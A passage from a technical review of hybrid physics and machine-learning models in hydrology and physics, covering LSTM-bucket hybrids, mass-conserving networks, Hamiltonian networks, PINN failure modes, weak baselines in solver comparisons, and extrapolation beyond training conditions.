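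Another hybrid had the wrong law, Q = S/k. It could imitate the true river only if k equaled 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 days when the store holds 10 mm and under 10 days at 100 mm. As expected, k rose at low flows and fell at high flows. A third hybrid had the right law and an unnecessary extra parameter, which became zero during training.

All these hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but their entropies differed. The hybrid with the true equation had the lowest entropy, followed by those whose equations could be reduced to the true one, and then by the LSTM alone. The hybrids with wrong laws had the highest entropies.

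### The results in real catchments

The pattern changed when Álvarez Chaves and colleagues applied the measure to 671 British catchments. The standalone LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of them, and the sound hybrid had the lowest in only eight. Median entropy was −151 for the standalone LSTM, −128 for the absurd hybrid, −113 for the sound hybrid and −111 for the single bucket.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the equations usually made the task harder. An LSTM alone only has to output the flow. In a hybrid, it has to find parameters that make the stores produce the right flow, so it also has to compensate for any errors in the stores' delays and losses. In the simulated rivers, the equations were correct and left the LSTM less to learn. In a real catchment, one store stands for a whole varied landscape, and the recorded rainfall may be biased. A model that conserves water exactly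 cannot correct that bias.

The 91% figure warrants some caution because the models in the simulated tests were equally accurate. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that this was not true for the real catchments, where the median NSE ranged from 0.80 for the absurd hybrid to 0.87 for the LSTM alone.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked more closely at a single catchment, number 73014. All the hybrids predicted its flow about equally well, but the absurd one had the lowest entropy of any model and the sound one had the highest. The researchers plotted the stores and parameters to find out why.

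In the absurd hybrid, the soil's capacity closely followed the amount of water in the soil. This keeps S/S_max near 1 in the formula for soil outflow, so any water that enters the soil leaves at once. The capacity averaged 84 mm, compared with 399 mm when the same river model had constant parameters. The level of the groundwater store also stayed nearly flat, which means it released water about as fast as it received it. During a flood in January 2005, the network sharply raised that store's release rate to match the peak. The three stores in the wrong order in effect acted as one store with a delay, which is a reasonable way to model a river.

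The network changed the sound model too, leaving the groundwater store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. This was hardly necessary, because the sound model already predicted the river well with constant parameters and the hybrid was only slightly better. Someone who used this hybrid to estimate how much of the river comes from groundwater would get a meaningless answer, even though the predicted flow was accurate and every store still had its label.

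### Can low entropy show that the physics is sound?

An anonymous referee advised against publishing the entropy study, arguing that a model's entropy does not determine whether it is correct, since even a model with unnecessary parameters can have low entropy. The referee wrote that hydrologists need a model that is more physically correct, not just easier for the network to use. The referee also wanted further experiments, for example with measurements of something other than river flow.

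Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied in their *Author's response* (2025) that every hybrid used an identical LSTM, so differences in entropy must come from the river models. They said that entropy had identified the worst model in the simulated tests from flow data alone. In one of their examples from real catchments, the sound model scored 0.900 with constant parameters and 0.923 as a hybrid, and the hybrid's entropy was −133, against −119 for the LSTM alone. They took this as a sign that the physics was adequate, because the network had little to add. They described entropy as one diagnostic tool among several, and the journal published the paper.

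Another pair of reviewers, Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, were more favourable but had a similar doubt. In their review of *When physics gets in the way*, they suggested that low entropy might only mean the LSTM had found a convenient way to reproduce the flow. They also thought that physical constraints could be worthwhile even if they did not improve the forecasts.

The study's results support the referee on the main point. The simulated tests used noise-free data and included the true equation among the candidates. Neither condition holds for real catchments, where the absurd hybrid usually had lower entropy than the sound one. The researchers also let the LSTM change only β in the sound model, keeping the other seven parameters constant. This altered the physics far less than changing all eight, yet it gave the highest entropy, because the network had to make every correction through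 one parameter. When they instead fed each river model's output into an LSTM as extra input, only the absurd model clearly lowered the entropy, in nearly 80% of catchments.

The published paper accepts that low entropy does not prove the equations kept their meaning, and it recommends inspecting the parameters and stores as well. In a later conference abstract, *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) call it "risky at best" to claim that a model is interpretable because it was built with physical constraints.

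### Parameters that stay fixed

A simpler way to protect the physics is to give the network only fixed facts about a catchment, and no weather data. The network can then return only one set of parameters for each catchment. A bucket with a k of 50 days releases a fiftieth of its water every day, and if that rate is wrong, the forecasts will be wrong too.

Accuracy is a better test of the physics when the parameters are constant over time. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also trained the three river models this way, across all the catchments together. The median NSE was 0.75 for the sound model, 0.58 for the single bucket and 0.51 for the absurd one. When the parameters were reset daily, the scores were 0.84, 0.85 and 0.80. Holding the parameters constant lowered the sound model's score by 0.09 but put the three models in the right order.

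Tsai, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *From calibration to parameter learning*, developed this way of training a network to set parameters. Hydrologists traditionally fit a model to each catchment separately. Because different parameter values can fit the same data equally well, a problem called equifinality, two neighbouring catchments with similar soil can end up with very different parameters. Tsai and colleagues instead trained one network on many places at once. They made the physical model differentiable, which means a computer can calculate gradients through it. According to Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, the resulting parameters vary smoothly across the map, while separately fitted ones often differ greatly from place to place.

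The method also needs little computation. In slides on a US Department of Energy website, Shen and Tsai describe an early version that fitted a land-surface model to satellite measurements of soil moisture. This version matched or slightly beat a standard calibration method while using roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Using one network for all catchments makes it harder for a parameter to compensate for an error specific to one catchment, because the same rule must also work for similar catchments. Sharing the network cannot remove a trade-off between parameters that is the same in every catchment, such as the one between soil capacity and β.

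In 2022 Feng, Shen and others came close to the accuracy of an LSTM in US catchments by averaging sixteen copies of HBV. They kept the recession times constant. Xia (2026) notes in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* that letting other parameters change daily added only 0.018 to their median NSE, and that most of the improvement came from combining sixteen copies. The model's estimates of evaporation and of groundwater's share of the flow also correlated well with independent data. But using sixteen copies gives each catchment sixteen soil capacities, which makes the model harder to interpret than a single copy.

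Xia tried to reach the accuracy of an LSTM with a single river model, without a network that resets its parameters daily. The model has eleven water stores, and a network sets its 35 parameters once for each catchment from the catchment's attributes. AI agents under Xia's direction helped find systematic errors in a simpler model and test a physical explanation for each. In rain-fed US catchments, for example, the simpler model predicted too little flow in spring and too much in autumn. Xia traced this to plants, which draw more water once they have leaves, and made the demand for evaporation respond to temperature with a delay. A network that reset the parameters daily could have hidden the same error by shifting them with the seasons.

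Xia's model was tested in catchments whose flow records were part of the training data, but in years it had not been trained on. Its median NSE was 0.863 in Britain, 0.765 in the United States and 0.778 in Australia, compared with 0.869, 0.751 and 0.762 for an LSTM. Averaging three separately trained copies of each model put the LSTM slightly ahead in all three countries.

### Catchments without flow records

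Most rivers have no gauge, so a model has to infer their parameters from attributes such as climate, slope and soil. Xia tested this by leaving about a tenth of the catchments out of training. The table shows the median NSE in those catchments for Xia's model, an ordinary HBV with fixed parameters, a re-implementation of the sixteen-copy model in which two parameters change daily, and an LSTM.

| Model | Britain (64 catchments) | United States (68) | Australia (56) |
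|---|---|---|---|
| Xia's model, fixed parameters | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.614 |
| One HBV, fixed parameters | 0.735 | 0.632 | 0.609 |
| Sixteen HBVs, two daily parameters | 0.739 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| LSTM | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.692 |

The differences in Britain were small, and when Xia compared the new model with the LSTM catchment by catchment, neither was reliably better. Neither was reliably better in the United States either, despite the gap between the medians. In Australia, Xia's model performed clearly worse than the LSTM.

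Its US shortfall was largest in dry catchments. Xia traces much of it to the step that turns catchment attributes into parameters. Catchments with similar attributes can behave quite differently, but the network returns only one set of parameters for each. Xia therefore altered the attributes at random, ran the model 32 times with the resulting parameters and averaged the flows. With fairly large alterations, the median score rose from 0.674 to 0.704 in the United States and from 0.614 to 0.708 in Australia, although scores fell in catchments with flow records. The parameters returned for an ungauged dry catchment are therefore only one of many plausible sets, and an engineer should not read the soil capacity in that set as a measurement.

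Xia writes that to show that each process in the model is real, researchers would need to compare the stores with measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation, and check the learned parameters against independent estimates of properties such as how much water the soil can hold.

Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) applied parameter learning on a much larger scale in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models*. Their model predicts hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of river. Its median NSE at 2,831 gauges was 0.683, compared with 0.461 for the US government's National Water Model. The network that sets the soil and runoff parameters also receives weather data, so some of those parameters can change over time. A second network sets the parameters for flow along the river channels and receives only fixed attributes.

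The maps of these parameters look plausible. The soil's water capacity is larger in the seasonally dry interior West than in the humid East, and river channels are rougher in the mountains than in the lowlands. Yang and colleagues write that such patterns support the parameters' physical meaning but do not directly validate it. They have not yet left gauges out of training to test the model's accuracy on ungauged rivers. Such a test would check the predicted flow, but checking a channel's roughness would require surveying the channel.

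## Physical laws imposed exactly or as penalties

The absurd river model in the British experiments sent rain through its stores in an order that no catchment follows, but its equations conserved mass exactly, as the sound model's did. Engineers often impose conservation of mass on neural networks that contain no river model. They can make it a hard constraint, which is built into the network, or a soft one, which is a penalty used only in training.

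### A layer that always conserves mass

Suppose 10 mm of rain falls and a network has to divide it among snow, soil and river. An ordinary network might return 5, 3 and 4 mm, which add up to 12. To prevent this, an engineer can have the network return three scores of any size and turn them into shares with a formula called softmax:

share of store i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the stores)

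Every share is positive, and the shares add up to 1 because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give numerators of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The stores receive 6.65, 2.45 and 0.90 mm, a total of 10 mm. The total stays the same however training changes the scores.

In 2021 Hoedt and others used softmax to build a mass-conserving version of the LSTM. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (2021) gives its equations, which in simplified form are

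m = R c + i x

c ← (1 − o) m,  outflow = o m

Here c is the amount of water in each cell and x is the day's rain. Softmax produces the shares in i, which divide the rain among the cells, and the shares in R, which move stored water from cell to cell. Each cell then releases a fraction o of its water and keeps the rest. A cell with 6.65 mm and an o of 0.2 releases 1.33 mm and keeps 5.32 mm.

Another method adjusts the network's prediction to the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the law. The values 5, 3 and 4 add up to 2 mm more than the rainfall, so the last layer subtracts two-thirds of a millimetre from each, leaving 4.33, 2.33 and 3.33. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) applies this correction, called a projection, to a simulated distillation process with nine outputs and four linear balance equations. The projection is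 a single formula, so it adds little computation. A network of the same design trained with a penalty instead still violated the balance equations.

Projection guarantees only that the outputs satisfy the equations the engineer writes down. If the network first returned 11, 1 and 0 mm, the corrected values would be 10.33, 0.33 and −0.67, which add up to 10 but include a negative amount of water. Softmax prevents this because its shares are always positive.

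### Exact balance with biased rain

A network of this kind conserves the amount of rain recorded in its input data, which may differ from the amount that fell. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that errors in these records might explain why ordinary LSTMs predict river flow better than conventional models, since ordinary LSTMs don't have to conserve water and can correct for the errors.

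Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this idea in 530 US catchments. They used two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, which disagree about how much rain fell over the years. Daymet probably reports too much in the eastern half of the country, since a conventional river model driven by it predicted far too much flow there. They trained an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving one on all the catchments together, and fitted the conventional model to each catchment separately. The table gives the median NSE, where 1 is perfect:

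| Rainfall record | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing the balance reduces skill only slightly. With the biased record, the constraint lowered one accuracy score by 0.01, which is within the margin of error and about a twelfth of the gap between the ordinary LSTM and the conventional model. On a second accuracy score, the ordinary LSTM did better in 323 catchments and the mass-conserving one in 208. With NLDAS, the ordinary LSTM did better in 249 and the mass-conserving one in 282. The clearest sign of harm is in mutual information, which measures how much the predictions reveal about the observed flow. The mass-conserving network scored 0.37 with both records, compared with 0.40 and 0.39 for the ordinary one. The loss also appears with the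 less biased record, so biased rain can't fully explain it.

Most of the conventional model's shortfall must therefore come from its other equations, which describe how water moves between stores. Frame and colleagues argue that these equations cause more error than the data do. Their results support this, because both networks predicted better with Daymet than with NLDAS, while the conventional model predicted worse. Daymet apparently contains more useful information about the rivers, and the networks learned to use it despite a bias that varies by region.

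The mass-conserving network could do this because some of its cells act as sinks, collecting water that never reaches the river because it evaporates, sinks into deep aquifers or goes to farms and towns. Surplus rain in the record can presumably go there too. But rain is the network's only input of mass, so it cannot add water that the record leaves out. According to *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), training in catchments with such unrecorded inputs can only reach solutions that depart from physical reality, and accuracy falls below that of an unconstrained LSTM.

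Frame and colleagues still recommend exact conservation for models of the whole Earth system. A small daily loss of water in every catchment would eventually drain the simulated planet, even if each river forecast were accurate.

### A correct total with mislabelled parts

A network can satisfy a physical law while one of its internal quantities is wrong, as the sink cells show. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain in a year, but the record shows 1,100 mm. The river carries away 400 mm, so the true losses are 600 mm. A mass-conserving network that predicts the river correctly has to put 700 mm into its sink, because it must account for all the recorded rain. A hydrologist who reads the sink as evaporation and other losses will overestimate them by 100 mm.

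Conservation also allows many internal arrangements, even when the data are perfect. In the example with three stores, it gives one equation for three unknown amounts, so two remain free. The network could swap the snow's 6.65 mm and the soil's 2.45 mm, and the total would still be 10 mm. The network that Frame and colleagues used has 64 cells, so a single balance leaves 63 of the 64 amounts free. The river's flow narrows the choice further, but not enough to determine the amounts, as the absurd river model showed.

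A similar count explains why a true law can improve predictions. *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (Koshizuka and Sato, 2025) studies models that are weighted sums of fixed functions and must satisfy a known equation. If the equation is linear, each independent condition it imposes removes one dimension from the set of allowed weights. The paper proves that the possible error depends mainly on the number of dimensions left, not on the number of weights, so a model with many weights can learn from little data without fitting the noise. The proof assumes that the true function satisfies the equation. It concerns the weights as a whole and does not show that any single weight corresponds to something in nature.

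The constraint does help interpretation in one way. Frame and colleagues point out that the cells of a mass-conserving LSTM, unlike those of an ordinary LSTM, hold physical quantities with units. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* likewise calls the network's resemblance to a set of buckets a meaningful step towards transparency. An engineer can compare a cell that holds 80 mm with a measured depth of snow, but can't do this with a number that has no units. The constraint supplies only the units, so someone still has to make the comparison to learn whether the cell represents snow. Adding more constraints can reduce the number of possible arrangements, and in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add rules about hydrological processes to a mass-conserving network.

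### What made Hamiltonian networks work

Hamiltonian networks conserve energy by construction, and they forecast many mechanical systems much better than ordinary networks do. The obvious explanation is that conserving energy helps. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested it by separating four assumptions built into the design:

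- The network predicts rates of change instead of the next state.
- Position changes only through velocity, and forces change only the velocity. Gruver and colleagues call this second-order structure.
- The learned energy stays constant.
- The motion is symplectic, which means that a patch of states in a plot of position against momentum keeps its area as it moves.

The experiments used simulated chains of pendulums and masses on springs. These systems have no friction, so their true energy is constant, which should strongly favor the Hamiltonian design. The test forecasts ran 20 times longer than the recordings used in training.

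The Hamiltonian networks made better forecasts. But when Gruver and colleagues compared networks with the same forecast error, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than the others. The energy error grew steadily with time in both kinds of network. The guarantee of conservation applies to the function E the network learned, which may differ from the energy of the real system.

For example, suppose the true energy of a mass on a spring is p²/2 + q²/2, but the network has learned E = p²/2 + 0.4q². If the mass starts at rest at q = 1, its true energy is 0.5 and its learned energy is 0.4. The network keeps E at 0.4, so when the mass passes through q = 0, p²/2 is 0.4. The true energy has therefore fallen by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. Such errors can occur even when the network fits the recordings closely, because its forecasts depend only on the slopes of E, and small errors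 in a slope can add up to a large error in E.

To test the symplectic property, Gruver and colleagues took an ordinary network and penalised any departure from it. The forecasts did not consistently improve, even when the network almost satisfied the property. They then gave an ordinary network only the second-order structure, so that it had to learn just the acceleration:

dq/dt = v,  dv/dt = A(q, v)

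This closed most of the gap, and on some systems all of it. The rest of the gap appeared in systems described by angles, such as chains of pendulums. In those systems, the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the accelerations, so it is easier to learn. For masses on springs in ordinary coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the Hamiltonian network had no advantage.

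This matters in practice for systems with friction, where a Hamiltonian network needs extra terms to model energy loss but the second-order network needs no change. Gruver and colleagues found that the second-order network matched an extended Hamiltonian network on damped systems with a fraction of the parameters and computation. This evidence comes from simulated mechanics and may not carry over to other conservation laws, but it shows that a network's accuracy can come from an assumption other than the one it is named for. Engineers can tell which assumption is responsible only by removing them one at a time.

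### The loss of a physics-informed neural network

Soft constraints became popular through the physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which Raissi and others introduced in its current form in 2019. A PINN takes a place x and a time t and returns the value u of some quantity there, such as temperature, and the physics appears only in the loss.

The convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at speed β, is a simple example:

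∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as sin x, the exact solution is sin(x − βt), the same wave moved a distance βt to the right. The test problem places it on a loop of length 2π, so whatever leaves at one end returns at the other. The loss has three parts:

Loss = average of (u(x, 0) − sin x)² + average of (u(0, t) − u(2π, t))² + λ · average of (∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x)²

The first part of the loss measures the error in the starting pattern, and the second measures the mismatch between the ends of the loop. The third is the penalty for violating the equation, averaged over chosen places and times called collocation points. A computer can calculate the equation's derivatives exactly from the network's weights, so training needs no measurements apart from the starting pattern.

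In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed that this recipe fails on surprisingly easy problems. They trained each network at least ten times from different random weights, tried many learning rates, and compared the average result with the known solution. The convection network worked only for slow waves. The second problem in the table is a reaction that spreads by diffusion at a rate set by ν.

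| Problem | Error with ordinary training | Error with easier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% |
| Reaction and diffusion, ν = 2 | 51% | 1.2% |
| Reaction and diffusion, ν = 4 | 88% | 1.6% |
| Reaction and diffusion, ν = 6 | 96% | 1.7% |

The last column shows two remedies that leave the network unchanged. For convection, training begins with a slow wave and raises β in stages, with each stage starting from the previous stage's weights. For reaction and diffusion, the network learns a tenth of the time span at a time, and its solution at the end of each piece becomes the initial condition for the next. The network's size was not the problem, since the same network can represent the right solution.

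Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the errors to the penalty. They plotted how the loss changes under small changes to the trained weights, and the surface became more rugged as β or λ increased. On this view, gradient descent gets trapped in a local minimum away from the true solution. Lowering λ smooths the surface, but the penalty is then too weak to make the network satisfy the equation, and the errors stay high.

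### Low loss and a wrong solution

Later work has replaced much of this explanation. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) continued training a network that had failed on convection, but with more precise arithmetic. The loss fell slowly and the error dropped steeply, with no barrier along the way, so the failed network had not been trapped.

They attribute the failures to the training algorithm's stopping rule. Neural networks usually store numbers in 32 bits. Near 1, that format cannot represent a change smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, yet the standard algorithm for PINNs stops when changes fall below 10⁻⁷. Training can therefore stop while the solution is still wrong, because further progress is too small to register. With 64-bit numbers, the error for convection at β = 50 fell from 69% to 0.6%. On three other equations that had become standard examples of failure, it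 fell from 27–98% to less than 3%.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, dispute that precision is the root of the problem. Xu and colleagues had used a dense grid of 10,201 collocation points, the points where training checks the equation. Andersen and Matsubara trained a 64-bit network on the wave equation with only 144 points, and it failed. The violation of the equation was small at the collocation points and large between them, because the network had memorised those points.

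The convection equation shows how this is possible. A value of zero everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly, and only the starting pattern rules it out. Suppose the network produces the right wave but lets its height A(t) fall from 1 to 0:

u = A(t) sin(x − βt)

The violation of the equation is then A′(t) sin(x − βt), where A′ is the rate at which the height changes. If the wave fades evenly over one unit of time, the average squared violation is 0.5, and if it fades within a tenth of that time, the average is 5. A true average over all times would penalise fading heavily. But if the height drops only between two rows of collocation points and stays constant at each row, the computed penalty is zero. The network then outputs values near zero for the rest of the period, with a very low loss.

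To fix this, Andersen and Matsubara penalise the slope of the violation at each point as well as its size, so that the violation can't rise sharply nearby. This made the convection network work even with 32-bit numbers, and the wave network work with 144 points. With 64-bit numbers and between 144 and 4,096 points inside the region, the method reduced the error on all four standard equations at least tenfold compared with earlier methods.

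Precision does matter in some cases. On the Allen–Cahn equation, one of the four problems, the violation fell at the same slow rate at the collocation points and elsewhere, so the 32-bit network was not memorising those points. More precise arithmetic solved the problem, as Xu and colleagues would predict. Overfitting explains more of the other failures than precision does, because it accounts for the effect of the number of points.

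The failures of 2021 are thus largely solved on the equations that made them famous, which are simple and all have reliable reference solutions. For a new problem, an engineer can compute the violation at thousands of fresh points after training. This requires no measurements and would have exposed the faded wave. Checking the largest violations as well as the average is useful. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026), a review of the field, still lists low average loss with local violations among the typical failures of soft penalties.

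### Weak comparisons and missing results

A network that solves an equation correctly is useful only if it offers something a standard numerical solver does not, and many papers have claimed that it offers speed. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined these claims for the equations of fluids and related systems. They looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that the learned solver was better.

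The review judged each comparison by two rules. First, it should compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster if one accepts a less accurate answer. Second, it should use a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Those that followed both tended to report smaller gains.

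McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and the standard method did better in seven. One learned solver with a reported two- to threefold advantage was about a thousand times slower than a suitable conventional algorithm. Another solver's advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7.

McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of this count because researchers already knew PINNs were slower than standard solvers, and instead used them to test for selective reporting. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 80% mentioned speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 articles on PINNs for fluids, only 8% did, and only 12% reported either measure anywhere. Researchers apparently report this comparison only when it favours their method, though McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of bias,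 not proof.

Two reviews from 2026 treat the problem as current, although neither repeats the count. *Generative AI in Turbulence* attributes many weak comparisons to authors from outside fluid mechanics, who may not know which numerical methods are best. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* calls the problem a matter of credibility and cites a controlled study in which PINNs failed to beat a standard solver on time and accuracy combined, although a trained network could take less computation to run.

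These results affect claims about physics as well as speed, because a paper may credit a physical constraint with an improvement that only reflects a poor comparison. Similarly, energy conservation got the credit for gains that came from the second-order structure of Hamiltonian networks.

### Recovering parameters through a penalty

McGreivy and Hakim did not cover inverse problems, in which the equation contains an unknown number and the task is to find it from data. Researchers often recommend PINNs for this purpose. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) gives the usual loss, in which training adjusts the physical parameter μ together with the network's weights w:

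Loss = violation of the equation(w, μ) + error on the data(w) + optional penalty on implausible μ

The parameter μ appears in the equation but not in the error on the data, so training can estimate μ only through the derivatives of the network's curve.

Jekic, Natsaridou and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems*, compared this approach with an older one. They generated flows with a known viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing), added noise, and tried to recover the viscosity with both methods. The older method guesses a value, solves the equations numerically, compares the solution with the data and adjusts the guess. Every candidate solution obeys the equations, apart from small numerical errors, so this method in effect imposes the law as a hard constraint.

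The older method was more accurate in most tests. On a two-dimensional pattern of vortices with strong noise, its typical velocity error was 0.0013, compared with 0.01 for the best PINN. The PINNs' estimates of viscosity were consistently biased, which eventually left the network stuck on a poor solution. Missing physics cannot explain this, because the loss contained the same equations that generated the data.

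A diffusion equation shows one way such a bias can arise. Suppose that ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x², and that the network has learned some curve u. The value of ν that breaks the equation least is

ν = average of (∂u/∂t · ∂²u/∂x²) / average of (∂²u/∂x²)²

Suppose the true pattern is a fading sine wave of height 1, and noise leaves a fixed ripple of 0.01 sin 10x in the learned curve. The ripple is barely visible, but taking the second derivative multiplies its height by 100, which makes the ripple's second derivative as large as the wave's. This doubles the denominator in the estimate of ν without changing the numerator, so the estimate is half the true value. A numerical solver would avoid this error because a fixed ripple does not satisfy the equation.

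Jekic and colleagues found two further difficulties. Harder problems required a scheme that automatically rebalances the terms of the loss, but with noisy data this scheme let the violation of the equations grow very large. It was also hard to decide when to stop training, because a network could match held-out data well before it had learned the physics, when its estimate of the viscosity had hardly changed from the starting guess.

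PINNs did take less manual work and expertise to set up than the other method, and their relative performance improved as the problems became more demanding. Jekic and colleagues note that PINNs can handle cases that many standard solvers cannot, such as flows with unknown conditions at the edges. The researchers tested some noise levels far higher than those of real sensors, and they did not tune either method extensively for each flow.

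Letting a solver enforce the equation during training may combine the strengths of the two approaches. *NewPINNs* (2026) does this and uses no penalty. For a simulated pattern moving at an unknown speed, it estimated the speed as 2.0017 with 5% noise and 2.0080 with 15%, where the true value was 2. Speed is in one respect easier to recover than viscosity, because an error in speed accumulates and soon puts the whole pattern in the wrong place.

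All of these tests used the complete equation, but real engineers often have to leave a term out. The simple machine described earlier, whose true efficiency is 0.65, shows how a missing friction term would affect the estimate. Its ideal law is dy/dx = θ, with zero work at zero effort. A method that imposes this law exactly can produce only straight lines. Given unlimited data for efforts up to 4, it estimates θ as 0.565, the same value found by the analyst who ignored friction. With a weak penalty, a network can follow the real, curved data, and the θ that violates the law least is the curve's average slope, about 0.54. As the penalty grows stronger, the estimate rises from 0.54 to 0.565, so no penalty strength recovers the true efficiency.

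## Hybrid models outside the conditions they were trained on

A wrong efficiency matters little if an engineer runs the simple machine only at efforts already measured. But people often want a hybrid model for conditions nobody has recorded, such as an unprecedented flood or a warmer climate. They expect the physical part of the model to still hold there, because a law of motion does not depend on which data an engineer collected.

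### What carries over and what does not

The hybrid pendulum computes its acceleration as −ω₀² sin θ + D(θ, dθ/dt). The gravity term is as accurate for a swing that starts near the top as for one near the bottom. The learned part D may not be, because training fits it only at the angles and speeds in the recordings. Elsewhere, its output depends on the network's design. Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro (2023), in *MetaPhysiCa*, note that the output of a common type of network, which replaces negative values with zero, continues in a straight line far from its training data. Suppose drag equals the square of speed and the recordings include speeds up to 1. A network that matches the drag up to that speed and then continues in a straight line at the same slope predicts a drag of 5 at a speed of 3, where the true value is 9.

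A wrong physical parameter can add to the error outside the training range. In the example y = 2x, a hybrid with θ = 5 and a residual of −3x fits the training data exactly. If the residual fades to zero outside that range, the prediction becomes 5x, which is two and a half times the true value.

In hybrids that must work for many different pendulums, another weak point is the encoder, the network that estimates each pendulum's ω₀ from the start of its recording. The equation is valid for any ω₀, but the encoder learns only from the pendulums in the training data. For a much slower pendulum, it may return an ω₀ typical of those it was trained on, and the equation then predicts motion that is too fast.

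### Simulating the missing pendulums

In *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) trained hybrids on 1,000 simulated pendulums with ω₀ between 1.5 and 3.1, then tested them on pendulums with ω₀ between 0.5 and 1.5. They used two of the training methods described earlier, the smallest residual and the comparison with a reduced model. With either method, the squared forecast error was five to six times higher on the new pendulums than on those in the training range. For simulated chemicals that react and diffuse, the smallest-residual method's error was about fifty times higher outside the training range.

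Their remedy, expert augmentation, uses the hybrid to generate the training data that the encoder lacks:

1. Train the hybrid as usual, then freeze the residual so that it can't change any more.
2. Choose a wider range for the physical parameter, such as an ω₀ between 0.5 and 3.5.
3. Simulate new recordings with the hybrid, combining values of ω₀ from this range with the friction inferred from the original recordings.
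4. Retrain the encoder on the original and simulated recordings together. For the simulated ones, the correct ω₀ is known.

With the smallest-residual method, this cut the squared error on new pendulums about elevenfold, to roughly the error on familiar ones. The error for the chemicals fell about fiftyfold. The method did little to reduce the error for a simulated electric circuit, whose parameters are hard to identify from the recordings.

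Wehenkel and colleagues also used 21 videos of a real double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another. Friction slows the arms during each 40-second video, so the researchers trained the models on the last 16 seconds and tested them on the first 12, when the arms move faster. The encoder had to estimate the speeds at the start of each short clip. After augmentation, the smallest-residual hybrid predicted the fast motion better than the frictionless equations or a network with no physics. Its errors in the starting speeds fell by up to half.

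Augmentation relies on the frozen residual being correct in the new conditions, which can't be checked with the training data. If the learned part models some of gravity's pull, every simulated pendulum swings faster than its ω₀ implies, and the encoder learns the wrong values of ω₀. Someone also has to choose a range of physical parameters that includes the future cases. Wehenkel and colleagues add that sampling this range densely may become impractical for a model with many parameters.

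### When the physics leaves out the main effect

Mouli and colleagues changed the starting states as well as the parameters. In one test, models trained on simulated epidemics had to predict epidemics with ten times as many people at risk. In another, models trained on simulated predator and prey populations had to predict populations that started with a tenth as many prey. A second version of each test also raised the physical parameters by about half. The hybrid they tested was again the smallest-residual method. The table gives the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the true values, so a score near 1 means the forecast is about as poor as always guessing the average.

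| System and model | Familiar conditions | New starting states | New starting states and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, network alone | 0.005 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Epidemic, hybrid | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Epidemic, MetaPhysiCa | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Predators and prey, network alone | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Predators and prey, hybrid | 0.42 | 3.94 | 1.28 |
| Predators and prey, MetaPhysiCa | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

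Including the physics improved the epidemic forecasts somewhat but made the predator-prey forecasts worse. The test was severe because the physical part left out the most important process in each system. Its epidemic equations assumed that the disease was not infectious, and its population equations assumed that predators and prey did not affect each other. Without predation, the prey in those equations multiply exponentially, so if the learned part supplies too little predation in new conditions, the error grows rapidly. This may explain the score of 3.94.

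MetaPhysiCa, a method by Mouli and colleagues, replaces the neural network with a library of candidate terms like the one described earlier. Training selects a few terms that all the systems share. For each new system, the method keeps these terms and refits only their coefficients to the first part of the recording, so it doesn't need an encoder to estimate them. It found the true equations in all three systems tested, the third being a damped pendulum. Its forecasts carried over to new conditions because the library contained the true terms, which an engineer working with real equipment can't assume.

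### Floods larger than any in training

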